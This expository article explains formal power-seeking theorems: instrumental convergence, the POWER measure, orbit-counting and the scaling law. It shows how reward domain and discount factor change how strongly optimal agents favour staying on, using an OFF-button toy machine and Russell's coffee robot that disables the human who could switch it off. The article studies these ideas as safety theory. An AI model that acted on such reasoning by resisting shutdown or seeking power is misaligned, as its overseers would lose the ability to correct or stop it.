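# How the domain of reward and the discount factor affect formal power-seeking theorems

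## What do the power-seeking theorems claim?

Power-seeking theorems give conditions under which an agent that pursues its goal as well as possible would, for most of the goals it could have, stay active and keep many outcomes within reach. An agent is anything that chooses actions in an environment, such as a program that plays a video game, and a goal is a rule that assigns numerical rewards. Researchers in AI safety developed the theorems to give a firmer mathematical basis to an older argument that advanced AI systems would tend to resist shutdown and gather resources whatever task people gave them. The theorems hold in particular mathematical models, and their conclusions depend heavily on what the reward attaches to and how much less a reward counts when it comes later.

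### From an informal argument to a proof

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". These include protecting themselves and acquiring resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the point to the example of a chess program. If the program's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play once it is turned off, then it has a reason to keep people from turning it off.

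The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual name in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. For example, filing a tax return is a fairly convergent aim for people, but we would not normally say they have a drive to do it.

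Bostrom's version already contains conditions about time. He argued that an agent would have reason to preserve itself if its final goal "extends some way into the future", and he listed a very high discount rate among the reasons why even a superintelligence might not develop some technology. (In his usage, a high rate means that future benefits count for little. Many machine-learning papers use "discount rate" for a multiplier, which has the opposite effect when it is high.) Still, he did not think that discounting alone would end an agent's expansion, because it reduces the present value of what a distant expedition uses up and of what it brings in by the same factor.

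Critics replied that the argument depends on attributing human motives to machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a magazine piece, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that artificial intelligence never needed to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct. In the public exchange that followed, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a toy model in which the agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human may switch the agent off, and a button lets the agent switch off the human first. Pressing the button is part of the optimal solution however small the risk from the human, even though nobody programmed in a wish to survive. LeCun answered that the robot's self-preservation ends once the coffee has arrived, and that designers can add safeguards to the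 objective. Zador thought the scenarios in which killing people is the best strategy were probably "close to a set of measure 0", meaning that almost no scenarios are of this kind.

Zador's reply is about frequency, which a single toy model cannot settle. Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, had spent that summer trying to prove instrumental convergence. In his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, he complained that none of the participants had seen that they should be arguing about how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, given a fixed environment and some beliefs about the agent's objective.

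In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published at NeurIPS in 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues study one class of models. They fix an environment, let the reward function vary, and prove that certain symmetries in the environment are enough to make most reward functions favour keeping options open. They also prove that an agent that maximises its average reward tends to head for larger sets of possible final states. The symmetries occur in many environments where somebody can shut the agent down or destroy it. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, traces related results from a 2015 paper by Benson-Tilsen and Soares to a 2023 paper by Krakovna and Kramár.

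### States, rewards and discounting

The theorems of Turner and colleagues concern *Markov decision processes* (MDPs). An MDP consists of states, actions and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A *state* is the model's complete description of the situation at one time step, and an *action* is something the agent can do in that state.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses a simplified version of Pac-Man in which the player stands at a fork. If he goes left, a ghost kills him immediately. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. If we add a corridor between the fork and the fruit, the model has five states: fork, corridor, ghost, cherry and apple. The last three are *terminal*, meaning that an agent that enters one stays there forever.

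A *reward function* assigns a number to every state. For example, one might assign 4 to the ghost, 5 to the cherry and 0 to everything else. The theorems hold the environment fixed and cover all possible reward functions, so a reward function can reward death and need not match the game's real score. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The policy "right at the fork, then the cherry" yields the rewards 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 and so on forever, while going left yields 0, 4, 4, 4 and so on.

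Two endless streams of reward can be compared by their returns. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 5 that lies two steps ahead adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.05. The return of the whole cherry stream is 40.5, and that of the ghost stream is 36. An *optimal policy* achieves the highest possible return, and that return is the *optimal value* of the state from which the agent starts. Here the optimal policy goes right, and the fork has an optimal value of 40.5. At γ = 0.5, the cherry stream returns 2.5 and the ghost stream returns 4, so going left is optimal. The two returns are equal at γ = 0.8, where the extra step of delay cancels the cherry's larger reward.

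The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which serves as a rough *horizon*: 2 steps at γ = 0.5, 10 steps at γ = 0.9, and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, about 35 per cent of the total weight falls after the first ten steps. An agent with γ at or near 0 is *myopic*. Only the next step's reward matters much to its choice, because it cannot change the state it is already in.

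As γ approaches 1, the sum of the weights grows without limit, and the useful quantity becomes the *average reward*, the long-run reward per step. For the cherry policy, the average is 4.9 over the first hundred steps and 4.99 over the first thousand. It tends to 5 because the two steps without reward at the start matter less as the number of steps grows. An agent that maximises average reward therefore considers only the rewards in the state where it ends up or the states it keeps cycling through.

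### POWER

Turner and colleagues take from philosophy the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The optimal value of a state measures how well an agent can do from there under one reward function. Averaging it over many reward functions measures how well the agent can do from there in general. Their refined version of this average, which they write in capitals, is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

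where V(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s under the reward function R, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and the average runs over some chosen distribution of reward functions.

The formula subtracts R(s) because V includes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, which the agent cannot influence. When γ is near 0, that reward makes up nearly all of V. If every state's reward is also drawn from the same distribution, the average of V without the subtraction would be about the same for a dead end as for a state with fifty exits.

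After the subtraction, the remaining weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on sum to γ/(1 − γ), which goes to infinity as γ goes to 1. The factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, rescales them to sum to 1. This makes POWER a weighted average of future rewards, on the same scale as a single reward and comparable across discount factors.

Turner and colleagues consider rewards drawn independently for each state, uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in a terminal state receives that state's reward forever, which averages 1/2 across draws. If an agent in another state can either stay or move to a neighbour and stay there, it chooses the state with the higher reward, which averages 2/3.

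| State | Average optimal value, γ = 0.9 | Average optimal value, γ = 0.99 | POWER, at either γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 5 | 50 | 1/2 |
| Can stay, or move and stay there | 6.5 | 66.5 | 2/3 |

In these two cases POWER does not depend on the discount factor, but in a third state from the same paper it does. There, the agent can stay put or step to a neighbour that leads straight back, so it can collect the neighbour's reward only every other step. POWER in this state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 when γ is near 0 to 7/12 when γ is near 1.

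One action *seeks* more POWER than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER. This comparison depends on the distribution of reward functions. If all the reward is on the terminal state, for example, that state has the most POWER. An action that gains POWER is also not always optimal. POWER is a mean, so a minority of reward functions with very large rewards can raise it, and Turner and colleagues give an environment in which the POWER-seeking route is a detour for most reward functions. They therefore prove separate results about which action tends to gain POWER and which tends to be optimal.

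### Two senses of "most"

There are infinitely many reward functions, so a claim about most of them needs a convention for counting, and this literature uses two.

The simpler convention draws the reward function at random. *IID reward* means that each state receives its reward independently and from the same distribution, and "most" means a probability above one half. For a Pac-Man that maximises average reward, only the three terminal states matter. If the distribution is continuous, ties have probability zero and each terminal state has a 1/3 chance of carrying the highest reward, so going right, which leads to two of them, is optimal with probability 2/3. But people who set goals do not assign rewards to states at random, and it is fair to ask why the result should apply to the goals they do set.

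The other convention needs no lottery. Take any one reward function and list every variant that results from permuting which states get which rewards. This list is its *orbit*. Turner and Tadepalli start from 10 for the ghost, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, which gives six variants:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Optimal at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
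| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Going right is better in four of the six variants, and the same would be true with any three different numbers in place of 10, 5 and 0. In the orbit sense, most reward functions favour one option over another when every reward function's orbit contains at least as many variants that strictly favour the first option as variants that strictly favour the second.

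The phrase "at least as many" allows ties. If a reward function gives 5 to all three outcomes, its orbit has only one member, which favours neither direction, so the condition holds with zero on both sides. An even split would also satisfy it. Turner and colleagues therefore add conditions under which the reverse inequality fails, so the two options are not merely tied. Turner and Tadepalli prove stronger results that give ratios. At the fork, the variants that favour the fruit outnumber those that favour the ghost by at least two to one.

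A majority in every orbit is a stronger claim than a majority of all random draws. Under IID reward, every arrangement of a given set of numbers over the states is equally likely, so a majority within every orbit implies a majority of draws. The converse fails because most draws can favour the larger option even if some orbits mostly favour the smaller one. Turner and colleagues prove the claim for all of the infinitely many orbits by using a permutation of states that turns each reward function favouring the smaller option into one favouring the larger.

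Orbit counting still assumes that every variant should count equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some variants than others, and they note in their discussion that designers usually try to write a good reward function. They answer that it may be hard to find the variants that do not reward harmful power-seeking, but this is a conjecture about engineering that orbit counting does not prove.

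### A machine with an OFF button

A machine simpler than Pac-Man, which doesn't come from any of the papers above, shows how the assumptions work. The agent faces a screen and makes four button presses. The first is ON or OFF, and each of the next three is 0 or 1. After ON, the screen shows the bit the agent has just pressed. After OFF, which represents shutdown, the agent can still press the buttons, but the screen stays blank.

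These rules leave two assumptions to vary, the reward domain and the discount factor. The *reward domain* is the set of things that reward is assigned to. Reward could depend on the state at each step, as it does in the theorems of Turner and colleagues. It could also depend on the *observation history*, the full sequence of what the screen shows, or on the *action-observation history*, which also includes every press. This choice determines, for instance, whether two different runs of presses behind a blank screen can earn different rewards. The discount factor determines how much a screen that appears after the last press counts compared with one that appears earlier.

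The theorems describe how reward functions divide between options in a fixed environment, not what one particular system will do. A split of four to two at the fork does not show which of the six variants an engineer wrote down. Someone who knows the reward function can compute the optimal policy directly, and it may well go left. Turner and colleagues say that they make no claims about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible, and they concede that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. Turner and Tadepalli add that training a system with a reward function does not guarantee that the system's goal will be that reward. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) writes that he *proves* "reasonably broad conditions" for instrumental convergence, and that he *predicts* that most possible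 formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, which requires premises about the real world that the proofs do not supply.

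## How does counting reward functions produce the tendency, and why is it stronger over observation histories than over states?

The proof works by pairing reward functions. If a reward function favours the option with fewer outcomes, swapping some of its rewards between states produces a partner in the same orbit that favours the option with more outcomes. No two reward functions share a partner, so those that favour the smaller option cannot outnumber those that favour the larger one. The argument is the same whether rewards are assigned to states or to whole histories of observations. Histories give a larger majority in the standard examples because shutdown leaves the agent with one possible history, while the number of possible histories multiplies at every step if it stays active.

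### The pairing argument

Turner and colleagues first list what the agent could do after each action, before considering rewards. They represent a policy by its *visit distribution*, which gives a state a weight of 1 if the agent is there now, γ if one step later, γ² if two steps later, and the sum of these weights if the agent is there more than once. In the Pac-Man example at γ = 0.9, the policy that goes right and then to the cherry gives the fork a weight of 1, the corridor 0.9 and the cherry 8.1. The return is the sum of each state's weight times its reward, so a cherry worth 5 gives the 40.5 found earlier.

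Each action now has a list of visit distributions, and its value under a reward function R is the best return on that list. Call the two lists Narrow and Wide, and write V(Narrow, R) for the best return on Narrow under R. Suppose some permutation φ of the states turns every item on Narrow into an item on Wide. Turner and colleagues then say that Wide *contains a copy* of Narrow. They also require φ to be its own inverse, which holds if it only swaps states in pairs. Let φR be the reward function after the swap. The proof has five steps:

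1. Relabelling the states in a route and in the reward function at the same time leaves the return unchanged. If the ghost and the cherry trade places in both, the agent collects the same numbers at the same times.
2. The copy of Narrow inside Wide therefore earns under φR exactly what Narrow earns under R. Wide may contain something better as well, so V(Narrow, R) ≤ V(Wide, φR).
3. Applying φ again restores R, so the same reasoning starting from φR gives V(Narrow, φR) ≤ V(Wide, R).
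4. Now suppose that R favours Narrow, which means V(Wide, R) < V(Narrow, R). The three inequalities form a chain: V(Narrow, φR) ≤ V(Wide, R) < V(Narrow, R) ≤ V(Wide, φR). Its two ends show that φR favours Wide.
5. A permutation never sends two different reward functions to the same partner, and φR belongs to the orbit of R. Every orbit therefore contains at least as many members that favour Wide as members that favour Narrow.

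The pairing doesn't work in the other direction. A reward function may favour Wide because of an item that has no counterpart on Narrow, and then its partner may favour Wide too. Any surplus of reward functions favouring Wide comes from such cases.

Turner and colleagues compare the result to a vote among the members of an orbit, which the wider option cannot lose. The guarantee covers one pair of options at a time. Most members may rank state A above state B, and most may rank B above state C, but these majorities can consist of different members, so most members need not rank all three in the order A, B, C.

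The same chain of inequalities holds if R is a probability distribution over reward functions, which could represent someone's uncertainty about an agent's goal. An IID distribution stays the same under every swap, so its orbit has only one member, and so the wider option must be at least as likely to be optimal under it as the narrower one.

### Proposition 6.9 and the left/right environment

Proposition 6.9 of the 2021 paper applies the pairing argument to two actions, here called wide and narrow, that are available in some state s. One list covers all policies that take the wide action at s, and the other covers all policies that take the narrow action there. The proposition assumes that the wide list contains a copy of the narrow one. Two conclusions then follow, each with a condition of its own, and both hold at every discount factor from 0 to 1:

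- If the agent can never return to s after the narrow action, the wide action tends to lead to states with at least as much POWER.
- If the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of them at s (or an action with identical effects), the wide action tends to be optimal over the narrow one.

"Tends" has the orbit sense in both cases. To rule out a tie at discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, the wide list must also have an item outside the copy that is the single best choice for some reward function.

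The condition about returning to s is there because POWER counts everything the agent can do from the next state onwards. If the narrow action led back to s, the agent could take the wide action on its second visit, and the narrow list would omit that possibility. The condition about other routes is there because a third action that led to the same states would change in value when the rewards were swapped, and could then beat both of the actions being compared.

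Turner and colleagues check the conditions on a small environment with eight states. From the start state, one action leads to a dead end. Going left leads to an entrance and then to either of two rooms, A and B. The agent can stay in B indefinitely, but it must move from A to B at the next step. Going right leads to another entrance and then to rooms C and D, which have the same layout except that the agent can stay in either.

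| After the entrance on the left | After the entrance on the right |
|---|---|
| B forever | D forever |
| A, then B forever | C, then D forever |
| A and B in turn, from A | C and D in turn, from C |
| A and B in turn, from B | C and D in turn, from D |
| (none) | C forever |
| (none) | D, then C forever |

Both conditions hold. The permutation swaps the two entrances with each other, A with C, and B with D. It maps all four routes on the left to routes on the right, so the right-hand list contains a copy of the left-hand one. The agent never returns to the start, and it can reach the rooms on either side only by choosing that side immediately.

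Two routes on the right, "D, then C forever" and "C forever", lie outside the copy. The first is never the single best choice, because the agent does better to go directly to C if C has the higher reward and to stay at D if D does. The second is the single best choice when only C has a reward, so the extra requirement also holds. Going right therefore tends to be optimal over going left, and it tends to seek more POWER.

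The proof doesn't require counting the members of an orbit, but counting them for a couple of orbits shows how large the majority is. Let γ be 1/2, and consider a reward function that assigns 1 to one state and 0 to all others. Its orbit has eight members. Left and right tie with three each, one member favours the dead end, and one puts the reward on the start state, where it doesn't affect the choice.

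Assigning 1 to one state, 0.8 to another and 0 to the remaining six gives 56 reward functions, of which 24 favour right, 18 favour left and 14 favour the dead end. The surplus for right comes from room A, where the agent can collect a reward only every other step. With 1 on A and 0.8 on D, going left returns 1/3 and going right returns 0.4. The partner of this reward function has 1 on C and 0.8 on B and also favours right, since going left returns 0.4 and going right returns 0.5.

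Going right is optimal for only 24 of the 56 members, less than half. The proposition compares right only with left, not with all the alternatives. A statement such as "most reward functions favour staying active" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the alternative to staying active.

Since the proposition holds at every discount factor, the copy has to match in timing as well as in outcomes. The five-state Pac-Man example doesn't meet this requirement. Going left puts the agent with the ghost at the next step and keeps it there, while going right puts it in a corridor where it can't stay, so no relabelling turns the ghost's route into one of the fruit routes. Results proved only for average reward do cover this example, because they ignore the steps along the way. Turner and colleagues concede that the symmetries behind Proposition 6.9 are hard to satisfy. As an everyday application,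 they suggest a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. The robot's optimal policies would tend not to break the vase immediately, because doing so strictly reduces the available options.

The machine with the OFF button passes the test if each state records the step number and what is on the screen. The permutation swaps the state after ON with the state after OFF, and swaps each blank screen with the screen that shows 0 at the same step. This maps the single route after OFF to the route after ON that shows only zeros. ON therefore tends to be optimal over OFF at every discount factor, although the proposition alone does not give the size of this tendency.

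### From one swap to many

One suitable swap guarantees only that the wider option gets at least half of the members with a strict preference. Turner and colleagues ended their paper with the open question of whether the tendency must be stronger when a million different swaps satisfy the conditions of one of their theorems than when only one does.

Turner's essay *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* illustrates its claim with an example that has the same structure as the fork in Pac-Man. An agent can take candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. If candy has strictly the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of chocolate or the hug gives a variant that favours waiting. Each reward function that favours candy therefore has two variants that favour waiting.

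Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version. Suppose that for every orbit there are N permutations that satisfy three conditions:

- Each one turns every member that favours the smaller set of outcomes into one that favours the larger set.
- Each result is a reward function that the model allows.
- No two of these permutations ever produce the same result, even if they start from different members.

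Then at least N times as many members of the orbit strictly favour the larger set as strictly favour the smaller. Those that strictly favour the smaller set therefore make up at most 1/(N + 1) of the orbit, and for the remaining N/(N + 1) or more, the larger set is better or tied. Turner calls this the scaling law for instrumental convergence. The guaranteed share is one half when N = 1, as in the original pairing argument, and 99 per cent when N = 99.

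The third condition prevents double counting. Suppose shutdown leads to two final states and survival leads to four. There are many ways to swap the two with some of the four, but only two of these swaps can be used together, because the copies they make must not overlap, so N = 2. In the essay's example, death leads to 2 outcomes and survival to 51, so the same reasoning gives 25 separate copies and a lower bound of 25/26. Turner conjectured that the true bound is survival's share of the outcomes, 51/53, but he had not yet worked out the combinatorics. The conjecture is easy to confirm when every outcome is a single final state and the agent maximises average reward. Across all arrangements of a given set of rewards, the highest of the 53 falls on each state equally often, so survival is optimal in at least 51/53 of them.

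The condition about allowed reward functions matters when people can express only some of them. In the Pac-Man example, suppose the software forces the cherry and the apple to have the same reward, and the ghost starts with 10 and each fruit with 5. Swapping the ghost's reward with either fruit's would make the fruits unequal, so neither swap is allowed. Only the original arrangement remains, and it sends the agent to the ghost. Turner's essay mentions the same problem for reward functions built from features, where the swapped versions may not be expressible.

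Turner's essay also extends the law from one situation to many. Suppose that staying alive is strictly optimal for 99.99 per cent of the variants when an agent maximises average reward. Turner argues that the death states are strictly inferior for all of these variants, so the agent will try to avoid them in any situation. This is true only while a better outcome is within reach. Suppose Pac-Man's reward is 10 for the apple, 5 for the ghost and 0 for the cherry. He goes right at the fork, but if a door then closes between him and the apple, leaving only the cherry and the ghost, the optimal policy goes to the ghost. The percentage therefore applies to the situation in which one counted the outcomes, and to later situations in which the same good outcomes are still available.

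In May 2023, Turner added a note to the essay calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that the essay treats reward functions as goals and real policies as optimal. This objection concerns how the theorem relates to trained systems and does not affect the counting argument.

### Two counts for the machine with the OFF button

In this machine, N depends on the reward domain. As before, three bits follow the first press, and the screen shows them only after ON.

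Suppose first that reward belongs to states, that the agent stays in its final state forever after the last press, and that it maximises average reward. Then only the final state matters. The final screen is blank if the agent pressed OFF, and shows 0 or 1, whichever the agent chose last, if it pressed ON. There are two suitable swaps, blank with 0 and blank with 1, so by the scaling law ON is optimal for at least 2/3 of the reward functions in every orbit. For continuous IID reward, the probability that ON is optimal is exactly 2/3, as it was at the fork in Pac-Man.

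Now suppose the agent assigns a utility to each complete observation history, with no restriction on how the utilities of different histories relate. (In this literature, "utility" usually refers to a number assigned to a whole history, and "reward" to one received at each step.) After OFF there is one possible history, blank-blank-blank. After ON there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, from 000 to 111. There are eight swaps, each exchanging the utility of the blank history with that of a different active history. By the scaling law, ON wins in at least 8/9 of every orbit, and under continuous IID utility it wins with probability exactly 8/9.

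The environment, the buttons and the agent's ability to plan are the same in both calculations. The share of cases in which OFF is optimal falls from one in three to one in nine because the list of things that can have their own value has changed.

The difference grows quickly with the length of the episode. Each extra bit doubles the number of histories after ON, while there is still only one history after OFF and three possible final screens. With ten bits after the first press, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 histories after ON, so ON is optimal for 1024/1025 of IID utility functions. With average reward on the final screen, ON is still optimal for only 2/3.

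### Why free histories count for more

In the average-reward case, four of the eight histories after ON end in 0 and have the same average reward, and the other four end in 1 and also share an average. The highest average reward after ON is therefore the larger of two random numbers, so there are two separate chances to beat OFF, compared with eight under free utilities.

Some of this loss comes from looking only at the final state, and some comes from adding up rewards. An intermediate case separates the two effects. In it, the episode ends after the last bit, each screen at each step has its own reward, and the agent maximises the undiscounted total. None of the papers works through this case. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, then at each step an active agent collects the higher of two draws, which averages 2/3, while a switched-off agent collects a single draw,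 which averages 1/2. ON therefore gains an average lead of 1/6 per step, or 1.67 over ten steps. The standard deviation of the ten-step lead is about 1.18, so ON comes out ahead about 92 per cent of the time.

| Bits after the first press | Average reward, final screen only | Total reward over all screens | Free utility over histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2/3 | about 0.78 | 8/9 (0.889) |
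| 10 | 2/3 | about 0.92 | 1024/1025 (0.999) |

With one bit, all three columns have the same value, because a single screen is both the final state and the entire history. With more bits, the total-reward column rises, but far more slowly than the column for histories. At ten bits, OFF wins about 8 per cent of the time under total reward, compared with 0.1 per cent under free utility.

Adding up rewards constrains the values of different histories relative to one another. With two bits, the total for 00 plus the total for 11 always equals the total for 01 plus the total for 10, since both sides add up the same four rewards. If an agent's goal is to show two different bits, so that 01 and 10 are worth 1 and 00 and 11 are worth 0, the equation would require 0 = 2. No assignment of rewards to the separate screens can therefore express this goal, but a utility function over histories can.

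Under the additive rule, eleven numbers determine the totals for all 1,024 ten-bit histories: the total for the all-zero history, and the change from showing a 1 instead of a 0 at each of the ten steps. Free utility needs 1,024 numbers, one for each history. Two histories that differ in one bit share nine of their ten screens, so under the additive rule, if one does badly, the other probably does too. Under free utility, the value of one gives no information about the value of the other.

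The contrast is sharper within individual orbits than across random draws. With ten bits, a reward function that gives 1 to a single screen at a single step and 0 to all the others has 30 variants. The 1 falls on a blank screen in 10 of them, so OFF is optimal for those 10 and ON for the other 20. This two-to-one ratio stays the same however long the episode lasts. If the 1 instead belongs to a single reachable history, OFF is optimal for 1 variant and ON for 1,024. The 92 per cent in the table therefore depends on assuming uniform random rewards, whereas the scaling law guarantees the figure for histories in every orbit.

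### Turner's pixel-flipping environment

Turner makes the comparison with a much larger example. An agent watches a black-and-white image through a webcam for 50 steps and chooses one pixel to flip at each step. If it starts by flipping the first pixel, it "dies", and its later actions have no effect on what it sees. If it starts with the second, it can keep flipping pixels normally.

With an image of 100 by 100 pixels, the surviving agent has 10,000 choices at each of the 49 remaining steps. Different sequences of choices produce different sequences of images, so it can bring about 10,000⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶ observation histories, while the dead agent can bring about only one. By the scaling law, flipping the second pixel is at least as good as flipping the first for at least 10¹⁹⁶ out of every 10¹⁹⁶ + 1 variants of any utility function over observation histories.

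The law also applies when the agent loses some control but doesn't die. In another version, if the agent flips the first pixel, it can flip only two of the pixels from then on. It can still produce 2⁴⁹ histories, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. Turner says that at least 10¹⁸² copies of this set fit into the unrestricted agent's set, but he rounds 5.6 × 10¹⁴ down to 10¹⁴ in a denominator. The correct number is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹. The error doesn't change his conclusion that nearly every variant favours keeping full control.

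To compare histories with states, Turner shrinks the image to 2 by 2 pixels and keeps the 50 steps. The surviving agent now has 4⁴⁹ histories, or roughly 3 × 10²⁹. For the state-based version, he lets the agent observe the time step and whether it is alive, makes the final images terminal, and has the agent maximise average reward. Death leads to one final state, while Turner counts 16 after survival, one for each pattern of four black or white pixels. He concludes that at least 16/17 of the variants favour survival.

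The figure of 16 appears too high under the rules he describes. The agent has to flip exactly one pixel at every step, so the number of black pixels alternates between odd and even, and only half of the 16 patterns are possible after a fixed number of steps. The agent can reach all eight, because it has plenty of steps to set the pixels it wants and can use up the rest by flipping a pixel back and forth. The guarantee should therefore be 8/9, unless the agent can also leave the image alone, in which case 16 is right. The figure for histories in the OFF-button machine is also 8/9, but this is a coincidence. The correction slightly widens the gap between states and histories.

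Turner concludes from these counts that instrumental convergence is strong for utility over observation histories and moderate for state-based objectives. He finds none for utility over action-observation histories, because a dead agent's ineffective actions then count as different histories too. He suggests that giving a random utility function over observation histories to AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideally intelligent agent, might be far more dangerous than giving a random reward function to an optimal reinforcement learner.

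The strength of the state-based tendency depends on how many final states the environment offers. It is only moderate for the 2 by 2 image because that image has very few. With the 100 by 100 image, a surviving agent can flip any 49 different pixels after its first move, and each selection gives a different final image. There are about 1.5 × 10¹³³ such selections, so an agent that maximises average reward over final states would favour survival in all but roughly one in 10¹³³ variants. The fraction is even closer to 1 for histories, because the order of the flips changes the history but not the final image, though the difference is negligible in practice.

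The ranking also depends on shutdown producing a single observation history. Suppose that after OFF, the OFF-button machine's screen showed each of the three bits and then went blank forever, while after ON it showed each bit and then displayed the complete record of all three forever. OFF would lead to one final state and ON to eight, so ON would be optimal for 8/9 of IID reward functions under average reward. But each option would have eight observation histories, so under free utility over histories ON would be optimal only half the time. Using histories strengthens the tendency when shutdown reduces the number of possible observation histories by more than it reduces the number of possible final states.

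## Why can rewards over action histories rationalize any behaviour?

If reward can depend on the agent's own actions, a reward function can reward the agent for whatever it does. Any given policy, even one of pressing OFF or twitching forever, is therefore optimal for some utility function over action-observation histories. This result establishes that such a utility function exists. It neither implies nor follows from Turner's finding that the option-preserving tendency vanishes over these histories, which means that equally many utility functions favour each first action.

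### A utility function made from the behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah brought into the debate about goal-directed AI the claim that every policy is optimal for some utility function over histories. Others had made the observation before him, as Katja Grace notes in a reply for the research group AI Impacts. For any policy that prescribes one action after every possible history, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to each complete history in which every action is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 to all other histories. An agent that follows the policy is certain to get 1, even in a random environment, because the utility depends only on whether its actions match the policy. No policy can get more than 1, so this one is optimal.

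Suppose the agent at the OFF-button machine presses OFF and then 1, 0, 1 behind the blank screen. This is one of 16 possible runs of four presses. If it has utility 1 and the other 15 have utility 0, it is the only optimal run. Any of the 16 can be made the only optimal run in the same way, whether or not the agent has a purpose that a person would recognise.

Grace describes a version that gives a reward of 1 at each step where the agent takes the action its actual policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. Over a fixed number of steps, this also makes the policy optimal, but it can fail if the agent's actions affect how long the episode lasts. For example, suppose the policy prescribes a third move that ends a game, while any other third move prolongs the game by ten steps. Following the policy gives a total reward of 3. An agent that deviates on the third move and then follows the policy for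 the ten extra steps gets 2 + 10 = 12. Giving no reward after the first deviation fixes this.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents on reward functions learned from human feedback, uses nearly the same construction to argue that rewards can produce the behaviour users intend. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as its users intend, and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history is in H. The paper concludes that if H is not empty, some reward function makes every optimal policy produce behaviour from H. In a random environment, this also requires that some policy can guarantee a history in H. If H required a coin to land heads, for instance, no policy could guarantee it. The paper adds that a learned reward model may be unable to represent such a function, or may need too much data to learn it.

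A quicker way to make any behaviour optimal is to give every history the same utility. Every policy is then optimal in the weak sense that no other policy does better. This result is less interesting because the agent has no reason to press 1-0-1 rather than 0-0-0, and because it holds in every reward domain, not just for rewards over actions. Shah's construction, by contrast, makes the agent's run strictly better than every other run.

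*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward function into a policy. A constant reward of 0 fits any behaviour if the planner outputs that behaviour whatever the reward is, but then the planner contains the entire policy. The paper also considers a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward. With this planner, a reward of 1 for the policy's action in each state and 0 for every other action reproduces the policy, and the reward function contains the information about the behaviour.

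A general preference for simplicity is not enough to exclude these reward functions, however contrived they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and a program that computes a policy needs only a little extra code to compute the matching reward function. They argue that such degenerate explanations are among the simplest that fit a person's behaviour, and simpler than any reasonable account of what the person wants and where they make mistakes. They acknowledge that the argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language.

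### What rewards on states cannot express

State-based reward, by contrast, gives all eight runs after OFF the same return at every discount factor, because the screen stays blank whatever the agent presses and the runs pass through the same states. A designer can make OFF optimal by rewarding blank screens, but cannot make the agent prefer 1-0-1 to 0-0-0 afterwards. Utility over observation histories cannot create that preference either, because all eight runs produce the same observation history.

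In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study such limits in general, for reward functions that can depend only on the state, on the state and action, or on the state, action and next state. They consider tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories. For each type of task, they prove that some environments have tasks that no such reward function can capture.

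Their main example resembles the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The agent acts in one state and then in another, and the task is to take each of two actions exactly once. At the OFF-button machine, this corresponds to pressing two different bits behind the blank screen. It fails for the same reason as the earlier goal of showing two different bits: the returns for 01 and 10 add up to the same total as those for 00 and 11, so 01 and 10 cannot both have higher returns than 00 and 11. Rewarding actions doesn't help here because the blank screen doesn't show the first press. After ON it would help, since the reward could be higher for pressing the bit that isn't on the screen.

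Abel and colleagues prove that no discount factor makes the XOR task expressible. In another of their examples, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state records only the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four constant policies better than all others. One reason is that, on a deterministic grid, a policy that goes left along the starting row and up everywhere else never leaves that row. It therefore earns exactly what "always left" earns, although it isn't one of the four.

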